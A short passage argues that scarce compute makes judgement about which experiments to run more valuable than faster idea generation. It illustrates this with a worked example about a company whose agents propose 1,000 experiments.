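Scarce compute makes good judgement more valuable. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, and its agents propose 1,000, of which 100 would lead to an improvement. If it picks at random, about 10 of its experiments will succeed. If agents write the proposals ten times faster, the company still runs 100 experiments and gets about 10 successes. If it got better at predicting which ideas will work, and so doubled the share of good ideas among those it picks, it would get about 20.
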